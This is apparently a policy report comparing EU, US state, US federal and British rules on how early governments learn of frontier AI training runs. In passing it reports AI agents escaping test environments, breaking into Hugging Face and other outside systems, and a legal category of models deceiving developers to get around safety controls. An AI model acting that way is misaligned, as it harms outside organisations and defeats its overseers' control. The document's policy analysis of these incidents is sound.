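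Informal contact has brought the Commission some news early. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about their models' break-ins at other organisations before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays a Reuters report. Because these reports concerned incidents rather than training plans, they are weak evidence that companies would volunteer the date of a run or disappointing early results, which no one else was about to reveal.

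### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify took effect on August 2, 2025. Developers that by then had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model for release after that date were to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission could already designate models and rule on developers' arguments, but it could not investigate or impose fines until August 2, 2026.

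The maximum fine is now 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, far more than the $10,000 fine under the American survey. The AI Office has also been growing, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an additional 38 staff to monitor AI companies.

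The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as August 29. Besides the questions about copyright and training data, the AI Office asked some developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Each request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but it is not a finding that the company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. By October 11 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

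After the summer's incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them formal requests. These may be the August requests and not a second round, since they cover the same subjects.

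Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a legally required report to the Commission about a May incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so this failure is better evidence of how a duty works without a penalty than of how the system works now.

There is much less public information about notices of training runs. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list doesn't have to include the date of each notice or the compute estimate. The European Commission's announcement that enforcement had started, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), did not mention how many notices it had received. The reported subjects of the August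 requests don't include late or missing notices either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers typically notify the Commission six months before a run, two weeks into it or shortly before release, which is the main thing they would want to know to judge how well the rule works.

### Disputes over the rule's reach

Developers can reasonably complain that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low. At the rental price used for the hypothetical run, that much computing costs about $12.5 million, which companies far from the frontier can afford. The European Commission associates systemic risk with the most advanced models at any given time, but a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

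For the notice alone, I don't think the low threshold does much harm.

A developer that has planned its run already has the figure, and officials can use it to distinguish a notice of 1.2 × 10²⁵ from one of 3.0 × 10²⁶. The complaint is stronger against the evaluations, security measures and reports that come with the classification, which could be a real burden for a smaller company. Such a company can contest the classification, but its obligations continue while the Commission decides, and the guidelines set no deadline for the decision. The Commission could raise the threshold, or the EU could set a low threshold for notice and a higher one for the other obligations.

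Models for internal use are a more serious problem. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act's obligations fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. In its guidelines, the Commission also counts a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. That might cover a model that runs part of a commercial service, but it is less clear that it covers one used only to develop its successor.

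Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before release. The Commission told Soares that advanced developers' obligations last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market.

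The official was talking about incidents during tests, not about notices, and Article 52 plainly expects some notices before a model is finished. So a developer that intends to sell its model in Europe has a weak excuse for not notifying the Commission before then. But a developer can say that it has not decided whether to release the model. If the hypothetical developer said this in March and chose to sell the model the following February, the Commission might first hear of the model three months after pre-training had ended. It might never hear of the model if the developer never sold it.

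The Act applies to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they train it. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative in the EU. If the developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is normally responsible too. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, and responsibility then passes to the company that sells the product. By then the model is already trained, so any notice comes too late to give warning of the run.

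The EU has considerable power to enforce these rules against foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google because they want to sell to Europeans, but using that power can strain relations with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares recounts. A missed notice would be a minor reason to start another such dispute, and the Commission might prefer to resolve the matter quietly.

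The Commission would also have trouble finding a foreign run that nobody had reported. Articles 51 and 52 put the duty only on the developer, not on data-centre owners, whereas the American proposal would have required reports on large clusters. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models, and the scientific panel can raise an alert. An employee could reveal a secret run while it was under way, but the businesses would usually learn of a model only once they could use it.

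## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, but none requires a developer to give notice of each training run. The laws mainly require developers to publish their safety policies, describe new models when they release them, and report serious incidents. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with duties that began before training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

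### The bill that began before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of more than $100 million. At the rental price used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $125 million, so the hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would easily have met both conditions. A run just over the compute threshold would not have been covered if prices had fallen by more than a fifth.

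Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced hackers
- be able to shut down promptly the training, the finished model and any versions of it under the developer's control
- adopt a written safety and security protocol, explaining how it would test the model for the risk of "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown
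- publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and send that version to the state's Attorney General, who could demand the full text.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones, at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparably serious.

The duty to submit the protocol came close to a formal notice requirement. For the hypothetical run, the Attorney General would have received the document by August 31, the day before training began. But the protocol didn't have to state the run's size, start date or location. The bill described protocols as managing the risks of a developer's "covered models", in the plural, so a company could probably have written one document and submitted it again for each run. The first filing would have alerted the state to a new frontier developer, but later ones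 might have revealed little except that another run was coming.

Owners of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model. The bill would not have required them to report this to the state automatically, so they might have known about a training run when the Attorney General did not.

The bill also covered internal deployment. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its developer could use it only for training, evaluation and legal compliance, whether or not it was public. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) described penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30% for repeat violations. For the hypothetical run, those maximums would be $37.5 million and $112.5 million. The penalties applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a late protocol alone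 would not have led to a fine of that size.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections, and Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) recounts that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, unusually for a state bill.

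Newsom's objections apply much more to the safety duties than to the filing requirement. Emailing a document to the Attorney General would have been a small burden for the developer of a large but harmless model. The focus on size cannot have been decisive either, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The filing requirement seems to have failed because it was part of a more ambitious bill, not because anyone had shown it was a bad idea.

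### Why the next bill was narrower

After the veto, a group of experts convened by Newsom wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would design their own precautions but would have to disclose what they were doing, and outsiders would have some means of checking. An analysis of Wiener's next bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains the problem this approach was meant to solve. A state that acts on limited evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities.

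Supporters of the narrower approach think disclosure is the best response to this dilemma. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving companies room to experiment by requiring disclosure and incident reports rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can keep up with.

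This is a reasonable case against writing today's safety tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring notice of training runs, which is itself a kind of disclosure. A requirement to report a start date and a FLOP count does not depend on which safety methods work, and it would generate some of the evidence that the "trust but verify" approach is supposed to collect.

### What SB 53 tells the state about a run

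California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) was signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes these as developers who have trained, or initiated the training of, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A new company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the day its run starts, but it doesn't have to tell the state. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

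Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the definition covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it. An official could learn from the framework what a company promises to do if a model shows dangerous abilities during training, but not whether any training is under way.

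The transparency report covers a particular model, but a developer publishes it when deploying a new or substantially modified model. If the hypothetical developer finishes training on November 26 and releases the model in February, the state can read about the model's abilities and limitations in February, at the same time as the public.

Incident reports can arrive sooner. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as death or injury after someone gains access to a model's parameters or the developer loses control of it. If a thief copied the hypothetical model in October and nobody was hurt, the developer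 might have nothing to report. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That could happen during training, and the state would then learn of an unreleased model within 15 days of the discovery.

An incident report can be short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the report's contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The state can share reports with the federal government, but they are exempt from California's public records law, so a developer has less reason to fear that a candid report will expose its secrets.

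Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The summaries are California's best source of information about unreleased models, including some that the European rules may not cover.

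Even so, the summaries cover the use of a model, not its training. If the hypothetical developer started using its new model for research in December, the first summary covering that use might not arrive until March, six months after the training run began. Officials might hear earlier if engineers were already using a partly trained version, but only if the developer regarded that as internal use and assessed its risks. The company must summarise whatever assessments it makes, so the value of the summaries depends on how thorough those assessments are.

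An employee might tell the state about a training run that the company did not disclose. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets them sue over it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced how many people the law covers. The final version protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips would know when a run started but might not qualify. Even a covered employee would have few grounds for a complaint, because a developer does not violate SB 53 by starting a run without telling anyone.

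A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about compliance or does not report an incident. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. The maximum for one violation is about 0.3% of the computing cost of the hypothetical run, and a company might worry more about damage to its reputation.

### California's first year

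In the first serious test of SB 53's incident rule, the state said that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho reports. Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, and the bill's text supports him on this point. It defined a safety incident to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen the law, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. Such monitoring would benefit the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

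Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the law as a whole. *Trust but Verify*, their study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, calls SB 53 a critical first step that will help officials make better decisions later. They want California to build up its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

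The study's evidence is mainly about how quickly the risks have grown. In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission. This supports the case for more reporting, but it doesn't show that SB 53's reports gave California any useful warning. The study is mainly a guide for officials who must decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Two of its writers have ties to the policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped to lead the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify", and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

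Their concern about recursive self-improvement also applies to training runs. The hypothetical run lasts 87 days, slightly less than one quarterly reporting period. If AI sped up research and developers moved quickly from one model to the next, the state could be reading about a model the company had already replaced.

The summaries and frameworks are also hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General must rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. It quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough." Wiener had left SB 1047's mandatory audits out of SB 53. California partly reversed that decision in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors,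 as reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted most of SB 53's structure, with some additions.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management and homeland security agency |
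| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Notice of each training run | No | No | No |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The state would therefore learn of a problem during training sooner, but only if the problem counted as a critical safety incident.

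The more unusual feature is registration, which becomes compulsory on January 1, 2027. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Because this covers development, the duty can apply before training starts. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts for official inquiries, but no information about training runs.

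A developer renews its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. A company that registers in January 2027 could therefore complete several runs before it had to write to the office again. If it trained the hypothetical model in New York without ever registering, the penalty would be $1,000 a day, or $87,000 for those 87 days.

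The office could perhaps use registration to learn about planned training runs without a new law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules. If it required developers to list their planned runs, a new run might count as a material change, and the developer would then have to update its statement. A developer could object that the legislature meant the office to collect contact details, not training plans, and a court might agree. For now, the main benefit of registration is that officials know whom to contact.

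Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. Under the law, large developers will send summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency and report incidents to that agency and the Attorney General (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The state also strengthened internal reporting for whistleblowers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

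The annual audit addresses the complaint that nobody verifies what companies claim. An auditor with access to a company's records might find a training run that the company had not mentioned to any government. But the auditor's task is to judge whether the company has complied with the law, and an unannounced run does not break it. Annual audits are also too infrequent to give early warning, since a developer could finish four 87-day runs between one audit and the next.

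### One national rule or fifty

The three laws may not last in their present form, because the technology industry and the Trump administration want a single national standard. Under federal preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a December 2026 panel that differing state requirements complicate operations for companies that work nationwide and cost small businesses the most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group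 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The argument about conflicting requirements is weaker for frontier AI laws than for state AI laws in general. Schruers's examples came from online child safety, where one rule may require age checks while another restricts the data needed for them. The frontier laws apply only to companies that train enormous models, and lawmakers copied definitions from one another. A developer can write one framework for California and New York, and can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

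Defenders of the state laws reply that there is no national rule to replace them. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. Congress has so far declined to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts at preemption has been a statute.

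The administration has had more success in stopping new laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, and that the bill then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

In November 2026, in a possible compromise, the sponsors of the main House bill changed their plan to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still act faster than Congress. Under floor preemption, a state could presumably require notice of training runs.

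Notification is nevertheless one of the better candidates for a national rule. If all fifty states required it, fifty agencies would hold the same sensitive plans, and a foreign spy would need to break into only one. Fiefia, who wants states to keep control over matters such as fraud and deepfakes, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A developer may have its headquarters in California and its chips in Texas, and the agencies best placed to warn it about foreign hackers are federal.

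## Voluntary agreements and the American order of June 2026

No American law now requires notice of a training run, so federal officials depend on what developers have agreed to tell them. British officials are in much the same position. Developers and governments have signed many such agreements since 2023, but nearly all concern existing models. No developer promises in the published terms to tell a government that it plans to train a model.

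### The pledges of 2023 and the testing agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to work toward sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same subjects, but the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

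A company could have kept all of these promises and still trained the hypothetical model without telling anyone. It would have had something to share only if it found a danger, and the phrase "work toward" left the timing to the company. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the central idea as companies monitoring themselves because federal rules could not keep pace with the technology. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, says in the same article that the White House knew in 2023 that pledges alone would not be enough. President Biden issued his executive order, with its reporting requirement, for that reason.

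The next agreements gave the government access to models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would do joint research on testing and safeguards. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025 and renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. (It has since changed its name again, to CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

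An agreement to test models gives officials some advance notice as a side effect, because a developer has to give testers a rough date so that they can arrange secure computers and the right specialists. If the hypothetical developer called CAISI in mid-November to arrange tests for December, CAISI would learn of the model about two and a half months after training began. That would help it schedule its staff, but it could not have warned the company about thieves during most of the run. The government has described these agreements without publishing their full texts, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them provides for earlier notice. The number of evaluations CAISI has done doesn't show how early it heard about each model.

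### What developers promise on their own

Some developers' safety policies include provisions for informing governments. In 2025 Anthropic's policy promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline. Google DeepMind's framework that year stated an aim to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a serious, unresolved risk. Both provisions depend on test results, so neither can apply until there is a model to test. Google's is also narrow, since it doesn't cover cases where the company considers its safeguards adequate. Companies can change these policies at any time.

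Developers have made similar promises jointly with governments. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on November 9. The governments include Britain, France, Canada and Japan but not the United States, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

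The declaration is weaker on what companies should tell governments. The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning only in general terms. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and other signs of coming harm, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A signatory could honour all of this without telling any government about a training run that was going well.

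One American document does ask developers to contact the government about events during training. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or evaluation. As ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. If the hypothetical model broke into another company's computers in October, officials might learn of the model and the break-in at the same time, while training was still under way.

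### Britain's promised law

Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests frontier models for the government. Sanger calls it far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, but it too depends on developers' consent.

Before it came to power, Labour promised to change this. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would require companies by law to share their test results and to tell the government if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability. The second requirement would have been formal notification, which Britain still lacks. Ministers would probably have had to replace the capability level with a compute threshold, as the United States and the EU did. After Labour won the election in July, the government used the King's Speech, which sets out plans for legislation, to promise only that it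 would "seek to establish" suitable requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

More than two years later there is no such law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee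 wants the new safeguards to apply during development as well as after deployment.

None of the ten gaps is specifically the lack of a duty to announce a planned run. But the committee wants the regulator to be able to pause high-risk training, which would require it to know about runs, so a duty to notify might follow from the rest. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposals of November 30 are further from Kyle's. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that he wants developers to be open about risks, report incidents and let independent experts assess them. He hopes for an international agreement at a summit in November 2027.

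Britain continues to collect pledges from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, after talks that King Charles convened. They promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

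### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the order aims to give defenders a head start. For instance, it sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

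Section 3, which covers new models, gave the agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified benchmarking process to test what a model can do in cyber operations. The tests would set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which ran the reporting scheme under Biden and contains CAISI, has only a consultative role in designing these arrangements.

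The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early in order to strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release, although news reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model finishes pre-training on November 26, plans to give the model to some banks and software companies on January 15, and will sell it to the public in February. The government's access would begin on December 16 at the earliest, 106 days after training started. The order sets a maximum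 of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that allowed two days of testing would still be within the terms. If the developer kept the model for its own research, there would be no release to count back from.

An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If the draft counted the days in the same way, access would have begun on October 17, when pre-training was only a little over half done. The developer would have had to hand over an unfinished model or withhold the finished one from its partners until February 24. Trump said he had called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

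The order comes closest to notification in the words "under development." A developer that asks about an unfinished model, possibly in the middle of a run, reveals that the model exists. But the NSA's tests measure cyber capability, so they require at least a partly trained model and cannot be applied to a planned run. The threshold also does not depend on the size of the run. The order would not cover a very large run that produced a model with weak cyber capability, or a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology.

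The director of the NSA can't designate a model that nobody has told the agency about, and section 3 gives no one the power to demand a model. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing new models. A duty to send a notice is none of these, because the sender doesn't need a reply, so the clause neither forbids a reporting rule nor provides a legal basis for one.

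Companies had little to object to in the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, and that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, did too.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, and the White House presented it to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still confidential on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say whether the companies had taken part.

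People who attended the meeting have disclosed some of the contents. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Presidential advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This omission is odd from the standpoint of early warning, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

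There is no public evidence that the framework includes a request for notice of planned training. The order didn't call for it, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Still, someone who hasn't read the framework can't rule out such a request. It could include a request for six months' notice, and a developer that wasn't at the meeting would have no way of knowing.

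The government has good reasons to classify the tests themselves, since a published threshold would show foreign governments what American officials consider dangerous, and a developer might train a model to score just below it. But the procedure for contacting the government reveals much less. Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, made a similar distinction in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some parts, but asked it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would favour those companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about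 it.

It was also unclear in August whom a developer should contact, which a formal rule would at least have had to specify. Yicai reported that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work jointly.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments over the summer, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It commits each company to four layers of control. On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

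| Layer | What the company does | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment | Process announced by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses the controls | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
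| Independent board committee | Oversees the work and receives the reports | First compliance review by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer applies during training, a stage that most earlier agreements hardly address. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies must ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. A company that did this properly would produce much of the information a government might want during a run, including early results on dangerous abilities.

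But the reports go to the company's own board. If the hypothetical model began probing outside networks in October, the controls should detect it, the internal team should check that someone fixed the problem, and the committee should hear about it. The accord does not require anyone to tell the government. An auditor that visited in September would know that a large run had started, but its contract with the company would determine whether the auditor could tell officials.

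Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. This would be an advance on 2023, since an embedded expert would see a training run directly. The passages that The Tribune quotes only commit each company to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator for independent assessments. They don't specify where these people work or whom they may alert. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

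Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The December deadlines also seem somewhat flexible. LaCasse repeats a description of them as binding, but in the White House statement the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet on time, and LaCasse found no indication of what would happen if a company missed a deadline.

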